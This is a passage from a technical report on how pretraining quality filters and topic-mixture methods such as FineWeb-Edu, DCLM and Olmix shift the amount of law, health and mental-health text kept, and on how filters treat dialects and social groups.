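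A lawyer's explainer should score much better, especially with DCLM's classifier, because a question like "Can my landlord evict me for one late payment?" followed by a plain answer closely resembles a thread from "Explain Like I'm Five". The tenant's own forum thread could also score better if someone has written a long, clear reply. FineWeb-Edu's score for the explainer is harder to predict, because the page must seem relevant to school and many law firms surround their explanations with advertising. Models that learn law mainly from such pages may become fluent in general principles but get little training on the exact wording that decides a case.

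The evidence on how clinical guidelines score is mixed. FineWeb-Edu's prompt penalises complex material, which should lower the score of a guideline on treating schizophrenia. But many pages from the National Institutes of Health pass the filter, and the model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts research papers well, so the prompt evidently did not exclude technical writing. A guideline with a plain summary at the top probably has the best chance of passing. DCLM's classifier may give a higher score to a patient leaflet based on the same guideline, and a model trained on the leaflet would see the main advice but fewer of the doses and exceptions.

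A patient's diary is likely to fail FineWeb-Edu's test, because the chatty tea review and the haiku post both scored below 1 in their original form. It has a better chance with DCLM's classifier, judging by the LiveJournal pages, though most diaries there are about other things. Rewriting the diary as an encyclopedia entry would probably raise its educational score. "I let my sister's calls ring out because I couldn't face being asked how I was" might become "The author reports social withdrawal". A model trained on the second sentence learns a clinical term, but not how someone who has never heard it might describe the experience.

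## What quality filtering does to the share of law and health text

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers score each page separately, with no target for how much law or medicine to keep. They still change the balance of subjects, because pages on some subjects tend to score higher than others. The resulting topic shares are the filter's implicit mixture.

Wettig and colleagues took 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, already filtered by layout rules and deduplicated, and scored every page with both classifiers. For each classifier, they selected the highest-scoring pages until they had enough text to train a small model, then used WebOrganizer's labels to calculate the share of tokens in each topic and format.

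| Topic or format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment Section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Legal Notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

FineWeb-Edu's filter more than doubled the share of Health and cut the share of Crime & Law by almost a third. The original text had about two tokens of Health for every token of Crime & Law, and the filtered text had between six and seven. DCLM's filter raised both shares slightly.

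Penedo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb using a different list of topics. Education and history made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu, while the share of a combined category for business, finance and law was at least half a percentage point smaller. Their comparison does not show how much of that drop was law.

The extra health text seems to matter in practice. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses FineWeb-Edu because its experiments required models with some medical knowledge, and even the largest models did poorly on medical benchmarks when trained on ordinary FineWeb.

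### From shares to retention rates

The retention rate is the fraction of a topic's text that survives, and it can be low even for a topic that gains share. Wettig and colleagues trained each model on about 29 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 14.5%, so

retention rate = (share after × 29) / (share before × 200)

FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 10% of Crime & Law tokens, 32% of Health and 4% of Social Life. Crime & Law fell from 6.2 billion tokens (3.1% of 200 billion) to 0.64 billion (2.2% of 29 billion), Health from 13.0 billion to 4.1 billion, and Social Life from 9.6 billion to 0.38 billion. DCLM's filter kept 15% of Crime & Law (0.96 billion tokens), 17% of Health (2.2 billion) and 13% of Social Life (1.3 billion).

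A topic's amplification factor is its share after filtering divided by its share before. Multiplying this factor by 14.5% is a quicker way to get the same result. A factor above 1 means filtering increases the topic's share. The table shows this calculation for more of the topics and formats that contain legal and health text.

| Topic or format | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|
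| All text | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Health | 32% | 17% |
| Politics | 16% | 23% |
| Crime & Law | 10% | 15% |
| Finance & Business | 7% | 11% |
| Home & Hobbies | 7% | 6% |
| Social Life | 4% | 13% |
| Knowledge Article | 61% | 28% |
| Academic Writing | 52% | 26% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 30% | 24% |
| Q&A Forum | 22% | 47% |
| Personal Blog | 10% | 16% |
| Audio Transcript | 10% | 30% |
| Comment Section | 8% | 22% |
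| Legal Notices | 5% | 2% |

The rates for Legal Notices are rough because the published shares are small and given to only one decimal place. The researchers selected about 30 billion tokens, slightly more than they trained on. Using that figure would raise every rate a little, for example from 10.3% to 10.6% for Crime & Law with FineWeb-Edu.

The 10% figure probably understates the loss of everyday civil law, much of which is classified as Home & Hobbies or Finance & Business. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps only about 7% of the text in each of these topics. Most text in these topics is about things like furniture and marketing, though, so the filter could be much more likely to keep a clear guide to tenancy law. Pages about law-making are classified as Politics, which the filter keeps slightly more often than web text in general.

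### Who wrote the surviving text

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu raises the share of encyclopedia-style articles and academic papers the most, and lowers the share of personal blogs and comment sections, where most first-person accounts appear. It keeps Nonfiction Writing, which includes memoirs and essays by professional writers, at about three times the rate of blogs. If the same holds for writing about illness, a journalist's published account of depression is much more likely to be kept than a similar account on a patient's own blog.

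Personal blogs, comment sections and Q&A forums together made up 32% of the text before filtering, 22% after FineWeb-Edu's filter and 41% after DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 10% of the text from these sources, and DCLM's kept about 19%. Most of the text from these sources is not about illness or legal trouble.

DCLM's preference for forums is unsurprising because half of its positive examples came from one. Its filter also doubles the share of audio transcripts, a format that includes court hearings and interviews. Pages that organisations write about themselves lose the most. DCLM's filter keeps only about 3% of their news and announcements and the same share of their "About" pages, compared with 11% and 12% for FineWeb-Edu's. These formats include government agencies' announcements and clinics' descriptions of their services.

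Both filters remove nearly all legal notices. Little is lost when the text is another copy of a website's terms of service, but some statutes may also be labeled as legal notices. Other statutes may be labeled as Knowledge Articles, which FineWeb-Edu keeps at about twelve times the rate of legal notices, so the format figures are very weak evidence of how many statutes survive.

### Mental health within the health figure

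The published table does not separate mental health from the rest of Health, so a large loss of mental-health text could easily go unnoticed. Suppose, as an invented example, that mental health makes up a tenth of Health, or 1.3 billion tokens, and that FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps only 10% of it. The filter would then need to keep about 34% of the other health text to give the observed 32% overall.

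Posts about distress that are labeled Social Life are not counted in the health figure, and Social Life has the lowest FineWeb-Edu retention rate in the table above. The label does not lower a page's score, since the quality classifier never receives it. But the low rate suggests that these posts often score low too, because they share their subject and often their style with the text that the filter removes.

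The table also lists topics and formats separately, so it does not give a retention rate for health blogs. Multiplying the two amplification factors gives an estimate, which would be correct if topic and format were independent both before and after filtering. For FineWeb-Edu, the factors are 2.2 for Health and 0.71 for Personal Blog. Their product is about 1.56, so 23% of health blogs would survive, more than the average for all text.

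The same method gives an impossible answer for health articles. If topic and format are independent, the original collection had 200 × 0.065 × 0.036, or 0.47 billion, tokens of Knowledge Articles about health, and the filtered text has 29 × 0.143 × 0.152, or 0.63 billion, even though filtering only removes text. Topic and format were close to independent across the original collection as a whole, but the assumption must fail for this combination, either before filtering or after it. The estimate for health blogs could be badly wrong too.

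The totals also don't show what kinds of health text the filters keep. FineWeb-Edu's selection contained 4.1 billion tokens of Health and 4.4 billion of Knowledge Articles, so all of its health text could have been encyclopedia-style articles. The actual mix is surely less extreme. The classifier tends to give chatty writing low scores, so it probably keeps a smaller share of health blogs than of health articles, but how much smaller is unknown. With DCLM, Health and Comment Section both gain share, so forum threads about health are probably kept at a higher rate than the average page.

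### Stricter filters in published datasets

Wettig and colleagues filled a fixed token budget instead of using each filter's usual threshold. The published FineWeb-Edu dataset is stricter and contains only about 9% of FineWeb's text. If the amplification factors stayed the same, it would contain about 6% of Crime & Law text, 20% of Health and 2% of Social Life. The factors would probably change, though, because a stricter threshold leaves only pages that fit the scoring criteria more closely.

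Crime & Law makes up a small percentage of the text, but it would still amount to about 29 billion tokens if the shares in the experiment also applied to the full dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on that dataset would have plenty of writing about law to learn from, though perhaps few examples of a particular kind, such as tenants describing a dispute in their own words.

These retention rates also leave out the text that earlier steps removed. Layout rules and duplicate removal had already cut the collection from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion, about 12% of its original size. Wettig and colleagues do not give topic shares for the raw text, so it is unclear whether law lost more than health at that stage.

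They also skipped the common step of removing Wikipedia and some other well-regarded websites from the crawl so that developers can add them separately. Wikipedia pages count as Knowledge Articles, so keeping them may have increased that format's gain. A pipeline that adds Wikipedia separately could have a different balance of articles and blogs.

### How much of the benefit comes from the mixture

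Developers use these filters because they raise benchmark scores. The gain could come from changing the mix of topics and formats, or from choosing better pages within each topic and format. To separate the two, Wettig and colleagues trained models on text with the same topic and format shares as the filtered text, but picked the pages within each topic and format at random. If this raised scores as much as the real filter, the change in mix alone would explain the gain.

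The models had about 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives their average score on nine benchmarks, score on MMLU alone, and perplexity on ordinary web text held back from training (lower is better). Percentages in brackets are fractions of the filter's gain over random selection.

| Training text | Average score | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 51.6 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2 | 34.3 | 14.7 |
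| FineWeb-Edu's topic shares only | 52.4 (29%) | 32.5 (55%) | 12.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's format shares only | 52.5 (33%) | 32.8 (63%) | 12.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu's topic and format shares | 53.8 (84%) | 33.2 (73%) | 12.9 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1 | 33.4 | 14.0 |
| DCLM's topic shares only | 51.8 (9%) | 31.5 (41%) | 12.2 |
| DCLM's format shares only | 52.0 (16%) | 31.4 (35%) | 12.2 |
| DCLM's topic and format shares | 52.8 (35%) | 32.0 (56%) | 12.5 |

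For FineWeb-Edu, the mix of topics and formats accounts for 84% of the average gain. The filter helps on these benchmarks mainly because it selects more science, history and health text, and more articles and papers. Its good results are therefore weak evidence that it picks the best health pages, or that the legal pages it removes are bad. A developer could get most of the gain by matching FineWeb-Edu's share of each topic and format and sampling at random within each group. A patient's plainly written blog would then be as likely to be selected as any other health blog.

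DCLM's mixture accounts for only 35% of the average gain, so most of the benefit comes from which pages the filter chooses within each group. Wettig and colleagues suggest that scores for individual pages may reflect details that topic and format don't capture, such as spelling mistakes and factual errors. These results weaken the case for replacing DCLM's filter with a random choice of legal or health pages, at least on these benchmarks.

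The percentages are less certain than they look. FineWeb-Edu's average gain was only 2.6 points, so a change of 0.3 points in the mixture-only model's score would move the 84% by about 12 percentage points. The choice of benchmarks also matters. The researchers left out a reading test called BoolQ because its results were unreliable. On that test, the model trained on DCLM's selection scored 9.4 points below the one trained on randomly selected text. Including it would have cut DCLM's average gain from 3.5 points to about 2.2.

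FineWeb-Edu's filter raised a model's perplexity on ordinary web text by 2.6, but copying the filter's topic and format shares raised it by 0.8. For DCLM, the increases were 1.9 and 0.4. Most of this increase therefore comes from which pages the filter chooses within each topic and format group. If health follows the same pattern, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu gets more health text than before, but that text is less like the health pages people normally write.

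Developers can fix the topic shares in advance, as Ettinger and colleagues do for Olmo 3. This prevents the quality classifier from shrinking law's overall share, but the classifier still affects which legal pages the model sees most.

### The search for finer counts

No audit up to 2026 seems to report the shares of law, psychology or mental-health text before and after quality filtering in more detail than WebOrganizer, though two large labelling projects come close.

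*Essential-Web v1.0* gives each page library-style subject codes and a DCLM score, so law and psychology can be counted separately. Essential AI reports that DCLM's usual threshold kept 205 billion of the 433 billion tokens (47%) in one selection of medical text, but only 81 million of the 235 million pages (35%). The kept pages averaged about 2,500 tokens and the removed ones about 1,500, so DCLM's classifier does not seem to penalise long pages in this kind of text.

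The 47% is much higher than the 17% for Health in Wettig and colleagues' experiment, but Essential AI had already chosen polished pages, keeping only reference and academic material with some reasoning and a high rating for technical correctness, and excluding blogs and comment sections. DCLM's filter still removed nearly two-thirds of those pages. The selection is also a poor guide to mental-health text, because each page needed one label for medicine and another from a list of related sciences that did not include psychology.

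In the newer project, *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) labelled more than three billion documents for 18 properties, including business sector (37 categories) and content type (18 categories). They argue that a single educational score may undervalue legal analysis, which can contain careful reasoning without being laid out like a lesson, but they do not test this on legal pages. They checked 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality levels and found some marketing and incomplete pages even in the highest. They give no shares for law or health, and the English web pages in their released labels come only from Nemotron-CC's high-quality portion, so those labels alone do not allow a comparison with unfiltered text.

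Anyone could use WebOrganizer's *Corpus-200B* to count how many health blogs or legal forum threads each filter keeps. The dataset contains the 200 billion tokens from the experiment, with a topic, a format and both quality scores for every page. To count mental-health pages, someone would first have to pick them out of the Health and Social Life topics. Wettig and colleagues also have a website that shows the formats within each topic before filtering.

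## How developers set the share of each topic

If developers use only a quality filter, each topic's share depends on how its pages score. Developers can instead fix the shares first and then choose pages to fill them. Most published methods set the shares using benchmark results rather than a judgment of how much law or medicine a model needs. Researchers train many small models on different mixtures, test them on benchmarks and pick the mixture that seems likely to score best. The choice of benchmarks therefore strongly affects how much legal and health text a model learns from.

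### A search with 512 small models

Wettig and colleagues adapted RegMix, a method from 2024 that treats the choice of mixture as a regression problem. They applied it to WebOrganizer's topics as follows:

1. They drew 512 random mixtures of the 24 topics. Some were close to the natural shares, while others gave most of the text to a few topics.
2. They trained a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture.
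3. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions after five solved examples.
4. They fitted a regression that predicts this result from the 24 shares. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
5. They used the regression to score millions of new mixtures without training any more models, and kept the mixture with the best predicted result.

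Models this small do little better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so counting correct answers would reveal very little. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte instead:

loss = −log₂(*p*) / *b*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and *b* is the answer's length in bytes. Suppose the answer is the six-letter word "appeal" and the model gives it a probability of 1/64. The loss is 6/6, or 1. If training on more legal text raises the probability to 1/8, the loss falls to 0.5, even if the model still gives a wrong answer a higher probability.

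The search capped each topic at 6.5 times its natural share. The researchers needed 30 billion tokens from a collection of 200 billion, so a topic would have run out of pages at about 6.7 times its share. Crime & Law, at 3.1% of the collection, could rise to about 20% of the mixture. The search also included a small penalty for mixtures far from the natural one.

The researchers held back 50 of the mixtures to check the regression's predictions against measured results. The rank correlation was 0.89 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag, so the regression ranks small models well. Wettig and colleagues warn that the same mixtures may not be best for much larger models. Training all 512 models took only about 360 chip-hours, roughly as much as training two of the 1.4-billion-parameter models on which they tested the final mixtures.

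### Two benchmarks, two mixtures

The researchers ran the search for MMLU, for HellaSwag and for the average of the two. The table shows the share of training text each search gave to the topics most relevant to law and mental health, with science for comparison.

| Topic | Natural share | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
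| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| Finance & Business | 7.5% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |

Tuning for MMLU multiplied Crime & Law by 1.8 and Health by 2.2. Tuning for HellaSwag multiplied them by 0.7 and 0.8.

The subjects of the two benchmarks explain much of the difference. Three of MMLU's 57 exam subjects are about law (professional law, international law and jurisprudence). Its medical subjects include clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine, anatomy and medical genetics, and two more subjects cover psychology at high-school and professional level. No subject is devoted to mental health. Many of HellaSwag's questions come from how-to articles, which probably explains why its mixture has nearly three times the natural share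 of Home & Hobbies and almost six times the natural share of the Tutorial format.

Tuning the mix of topics for MMLU almost doubles the share of Crime & Law but cuts Home & Hobbies, where WebOrganizer puts renting, to less than a fifth of its natural share. A model trained on this mix would learn from more criminal cases and fewer threads like the tenant's. In a training set of 29 billion tokens, Social Life would shrink from about 1.4 billion tokens to 29 million, losing some posts about grief, divorce or an abusive partner. A professional psychology exam tests whether a model knows the criteria for a disorder, which it can learn without reading many such posts.

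Tuning the topic mixture for one benchmark lowered the larger test model's score on the other. When the mixture was tuned for MMLU, the model's MMLU score rose from 30.3 to 32.3 and its HellaSwag score fell from 57.5 to 52.7. When the mixture was tuned for HellaSwag, its HellaSwag score rose to 60.1 and its MMLU score fell slightly to 30.1. Wettig and colleagues do not break the MMLU scores down by subject, so the extra legal text may have helped with law questions or with neighbouring subjects such as politics and history.

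They ran the same search on formats. Tuning for MMLU raised the share of Academic Writing from 2.7% to 16.8%, and tuning for either benchmark alone raised the share of personal blogs. Tuning for both at once reduced blogs from 22.9% to 19.7%, perhaps because academic writing and tutorials together made up 37% of the text. Audio Transcript, the format for court hearings, fell from 2.5% to 0.1%.

### A separate quality threshold for each topic

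Wettig and colleagues then combined the mixture with a quality filter. They multiplied each topic's share by each format's share to get a target for all 576 pairs, such as health blogs or legal news articles. If a pair had too few pages, they took all of them and took more from the other pairs to compensate. Within each pair, they selected the pages with the highest quality scores until they reached the target. They therefore ranked each page only against pages of the same topic and format, and the score a page needed depended on the pair's target.

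The table compares the resulting retention rates with those from FineWeb-Edu's filter alone. The combined method's figures are derived from the target shares, so they are approximate for pairs that had too few pages to meet their targets.

| Topic | Kept by FineWeb-Edu alone | Kept with the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Crime & Law | 10% | 18% |
| Health | 32% | 16% |
| Social Life | 4% | 15% |
| Home & Hobbies | 7% | 27% |
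| Finance & Business | 7% | 7% |

Combining the mixture with FineWeb-Edu's quality filter raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 54.2 to 56.2, and combining it with DCLM's raised the score from 55.1 to 56.1. The mixture alone scored 54.6, slightly above FineWeb-Edu's filter alone.

This method looks like a good remedy for legal text. It keeps almost twice as much Crime & Law text and nearly four times as much Home & Hobbies text as the filter alone, and the average score rises. This offers some reassurance to developers who worry that a lower threshold for law would harm a model. First-person accounts probably benefit as well, because a patient's diary no longer has to score higher than an encyclopedia article. The target for personal blogs was 19.7% of the text, compared with 16.2% under FineWeb-Edu's filter.

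The evidence that the added legal text is itself useful is much weaker. With FineWeb-Edu, HellaSwag rose from 56.0 to 62.5, which accounts for more than a third of the total gain. MMLU, the only one of the nine benchmarks with law questions, hardly changed (34.3 to 34.2), even though the share of law rose by about 70% and the share of health halved. Gains in some subjects may have cancelled losses in others.

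Separate thresholds also leave the ranking within each group unchanged. FineWeb-Edu's classifier still gives the highest scores to the legal pages that most resemble school lessons, and a lower threshold only admits pages further down the ranking. Statutes don't benefit if the format classifier labels them Legal Notices, because the combined mixture cuts that format from 0.6% of the text to 0.1%. Because the shares are based on benchmarks, law's share rises only when the chosen benchmarks favour it. If the researchers had tuned for HellaSwag alone, Crime & Law would have received 2.1%, slightly less than it gets under FineWeb-Edu's filter.

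The selection step does not require benchmark-tuned shares. A developer could set a minimum for Crime & Law by hand and use the same procedure to fill it.

### Law's share in Olmix

The Allen Institute developed a more elaborate method for Olmo 3, which Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe and test. They train models of 30 million parameters, and recommend at least 3(*m* + 1) of them for *m* groups of text, or 75 for 24 topics. For each benchmark task *i*, they fit a separate formula:

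predicted loss = *c*ᵢ + exp(*a*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₘ*p*ₘ)

Each *p* is the share of one group, and each *a* measures how that group affects the task. If legal text helps with a task, its *a* is negative, and a larger share of it lowers the predicted loss. The method then searches for the shares with the lowest average loss over 52 tasks, with a penalty for moving far from the natural mixture.

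It also limits repetition. If developers are willing to repeat a group of *N* tokens up to *k* times, that group can supply at most *kN*/*R* of a training set of *R* tokens. The researchers set *k* at 4, citing earlier evidence that up to four repetitions do almost no harm. Their web collection has 170 billion tokens of Crime & Law, so the topic could fill at most 4 × 170 / 6,000, or about 11%, of a training set of 6 trillion tokens. Its natural share is well below that limit.

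Chen and colleagues tested the method by simulating a model's development, with datasets added, changed or removed over five rounds. The final collection had 64 groups, including web pages and academic PDFs sorted by WebOrganizer's topics, plus code, mathematics and Wikipedia. The team compared recalculating the whole mixture after every round with an approach that kept many of the earlier ratios and needed less computation.

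| Group | Natural share | Recalculated mixture | Cheaper mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime & Law, web pages | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Crime & Law, PDFs | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| Health, web pages | 6.3% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Health, PDFs | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Social Life, web pages | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

In the recalculated mixture, law lost nearly two-thirds of its share, while health gained slightly. In the one that took less computation, law lost about five-sixths of its share and health lost less than a third. Some of law's loss was inevitable because code and mathematics took up more of the mixture. Code rose from 2% of the text to 19% in the recalculated mixture, and a set of mathematical web pages rose from 0.5% to 13.6%, the most that the repetition limit allowed. But law's share of the web text also fell, from 3.4% to 1.9%, while health's rose from 7.9% to 13.5%.

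The list of tasks suggests why. Half of the 52 tasks are in mathematics or code. Medicine has its own exam benchmark, MedMCQA, as well as MMLU's medical subjects. Law has only its three MMLU subjects, which belong to a group of 13 humanities subjects that counts as one task. If the subjects within each group have equal weight, law questions determine about 0.4% of the average (3/13 of 1/52), and the two psychology subjects, in a group of 12, determine about 0.3%. MedMCQA alone determines 1.9%. Keeping legal text for the sake of legal knowledge can therefore barely raise the average that the method optimises.

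The two mixtures performed almost equally well, although the recalculated one contained more than twice as much law. It improved the average loss by 12.2% over the natural mixture, and the cheaper one improved it by 12.0%. These benchmarks are evidently a poor way to judge how much law a model needs. A developer could probably restore some of the lost legal text without making the average score much worse.

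The mixtures come from experiments with one-billion-parameter models, so they are not the shares in the released Olmo 3 models. Olmo 3's developers used a similar procedure and also greatly increased science and software development among their web pages. They worked out their web topic shares on DCLM's collection while their own was still in preparation, and assumed that the same preferences would apply to both. They found that switching to benchmarks for mathematics, code or question answering produced mixtures suited to those skills, so law benchmarks might well have raised the share of law.

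### Dropping the worst pages and repeating the best

After developers set a topic's share, they must decide which of its pages to use. A flat filter keeps one copy of each of the best pages. To get 250 billion tokens from a collection of a trillion, it would keep the top quarter. Olmo 3's developers got better results by including several copies of the top 5% and single copies of other good pages.

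For each of the 24 topics, the developers used a curve that gives the number of copies of a page at each level of quality. The area under the curve is the average number of copies per page, which is determined by the topic's target share and the length of training. No page may appear more than seven times. In the developers' example, the bottom 40% of pages get no copies and the top 5% get seven.

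Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and needs to supply 150 billion. If the top 5% is repeated seven times, it supplies 35 billion. The bottom 40% is dropped, so the other 55 billion tokens must supply the remaining 115 billion, or about two copies each. If the mixture called for only 50 billion tokens, the developers would have to drop more pages, repeat fewer, or both. Cutting law's share can therefore remove more legal pages as well as reduce repetition.

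The curve makes better pages on a topic appear more often than weaker ones. A flat filter includes an excellent page and one that barely passes once each, while the example curve includes the excellent page seven times.

The quality classifier was trained on the same positive examples as DCLM's, plus two collections of chatbot conversations, so it probably also favors helpful answers. If a lawyer's explainer about eviction ranked in the top 5% and the statute it describes ranked in the bottom 40%, the model would train on the explainer seven times, including any mistakes in it, and never on the statute. The same could happen with a popular article on antidepressants and a dense guideline on how to stop taking them. Ranking each format separately could limit this effect, but Olmo 3's developers don't do this.

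### Simpler ways to balance topics

Developers can also change the balance of topics without an elaborate search. When Parmar and colleagues sampled training text by subject label, the average score on general benchmarks rose from 56.8 to about 57.4. Sampling by toxicity had lowered scores in the same series of tests. If they gave the subjects roughly equal weight, as they did with the toxicity groups, a scarce subject such as law would have made up a much larger share of the training text. But a gain of about 0.6 points is small, and the average does not show which subjects produced it.

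Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, tested individual topics more directly. They grouped the 591 million documents of SlimPajama, an open training set, into 10,000 clusters by similarity. GPT-4o summarised a sample from each cluster, and further rounds of grouping and naming reduced the clusters to 12 topics, including Law, Health and Relationships. The labels are rough. When asked to name the best topics for a document, GPT-4o put the assigned label first only 57% of the time, though it included the label in its top three 81% of the time.

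Researchers trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens drawn evenly from a text collection, then on 30 billion more in which one topic made up 30% of the text. Extra science text improved the average score most. Extra text about relationships raised it by 0.88 points and extra health text by 0.79, compared with a model trained on 60 billion randomly chosen tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models from scratch. Increasing the share of all three topics together gave the largest improvement, 1.74 points, while reducing the share of entertainment text gave an improvement of 1.09 points.

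The result for relationships is the most relevant to mental health, because posts about family conflict, loneliness and separation could fall under that label. The MMLU-tuned mixture, by contrast, almost eliminated Social Life. Peng and colleagues also used different benchmarks. Four of their nine tests covered common sense, including one about social situations, but they did not use MMLU, and none of the nine tested knowledge of law or medicine. Their results show that text about relationships and health can be useful well beyond its own subject, which is a reason to keep it whether or not it improves scores on psychology questions.

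Companies that train much larger models have described similar methods but given few numbers. According to Wettig and colleagues, Meta used a classifier of knowledge types to reduce over-represented text in the training data for Llama 3 in 2024. Peng and colleagues write that Meta reduced arts and entertainment text, and complain that it did not publish detailed topic weights. Cutting entertainment leaves more room for other topics, so the shares of law and health may both have grown, but by an unknown amount.

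In 2025, Alibaba reported that Qwen3's developers had labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. They then used experiments with small models to choose text by individual document instead of by whole topic. In principle, such detailed labels would let them keep a tenancy statute and drop a furniture advertisement, even if a broader system put both under the same heading. Alibaba did not publish the resulting shares of law or health text.

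## Dialect speakers and minority groups in filtered text

Developers can set how much of the training data covers law or health, but classifier scores still affect whose writing is included. Two posts about the same court hearing, in the same format, can get different scores because their writers use different varieties of English. Developers rarely know who wrote a web page, so researchers have studied the effect on writers indirectly, through dialect, location, self-descriptions and mentions of particular groups.

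### Early findings on dialect and income

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with and without its word list, using a classifier to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The classifier had learned from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census figures on race and ethnicity, so it links wording to the population of an area rather than to the writer.

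| Most likely variety | Pages the word list removed | Share of pages in the final C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The word list removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate of pages in White-aligned English. It cannot account for who is speaking, and Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

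They also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and found that words for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. When they read a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore the sort of text the list was meant to catch, but the removed pages also included debates about same-sex marriage laws.

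Quality classifiers can favour text from some places over others. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish about 300 million tokens of Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from the same amount of ordinary web text. When they ran it on articles from US high school newspapers, it was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthier, better-educated or urban area. The ratings did not match other measures of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Students wrote all the articles, so the differences cannot be between professional and amateur writers, although larger schools may have more help with editing.

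### Websites whose owners describe themselves

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in 24 Common Crawl snapshots, and used what the owners said about themselves on those pages to identify their interests, occupations and countries. They then ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each website.

Four of the filters were quality classifiers, each trained to prefer a different mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia. A fifth scored pages by how predictable they were to a model trained on Wikipedia. The sixth was a set of layout rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, and the other four identified English text. For most of the scoring filters, the researchers examined the pages with the top 10% and bottom 10% of scores. If a filter treats a group neutrally, about 10% of the group's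 pages should be in the top 10% and about 10% in the bottom.

The table shows the published results for law and mental health. The comparison figures for the occupations cover all individuals, and those for the two topics cover all websites. The health topic combines mental health with other health care.

| Group | Filter | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors | Gopher rules | 16% removed | 26% |
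| Psychotherapists | Gopher rules | 17% removed | 26% |
| Law websites | Gopher rules | 19% removed | 28% |
| Health and mental-health websites | Gopher rules | 21% removed | 28% |
| Law clerks | Wikipedia predictability | 30% in the top group | 12% |
| Lawyers | Wikipedia predictability | 23% in the top group | 12% |
| Counsellors | CLD3 (language) | 30% in the top group | 12% |
| Family therapists | CLD3 (language) | 22% in the top group | 12% |

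Lawyers and counsellors do well under the filters. They mostly write ordinary paragraphs, while the Gopher rules remove pages with fewer than 50 words or a lot of repetition. Those rules remove 47% of pages from fashion websites, because these often consist of pictures and product names. Lucy and colleagues list the ten occupations or social roles that each filter favours most and the ten it favours least. Lawyers and therapists are never among the least favoured. They appear in neither list for the four quality classifiers, so those classifiers probably affect them only moderately.

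A counsellor's website is very different from a client's account of counselling, though, and the lists have no entry for patients, tenants or defendants. The closest entries are for parents. The classifier trained on Wikipedia put about 20% of pages by people who call themselves "mama", "momma" or "mommy" in its bottom group, compared with 8% of pages by individuals in general. Some parents blog about postnatal depression or caring for a disabled child, but Lucy and colleagues do not report what these pages were about.

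All five model-based quality filters tended to give higher scores to pages by people in more prestigious occupations. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige accounts for only about 3–5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Using an occupation's vocabulary raised scores for people in roles that a filter already favoured, but it did not help people in the lowest-scoring roles and sometimes lowered their scores. A law clerk might therefore gain from using technical terms, but a home inspector would not, because that role is among the least favoured.

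Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to score higher than individuals because organisations can afford editors, but nearly every filter scored individuals higher. They tested filters older than FineWeb-Edu's, and many of the organisations in their data are shops with short, repetitive pages, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with FineWeb-Edu's low retention rate for personal blogs.

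### English from outside the main English-speaking countries

Several of the ten filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. CLD2, one of the language filters, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The difference was much smaller for the Gopher rules, which removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe.

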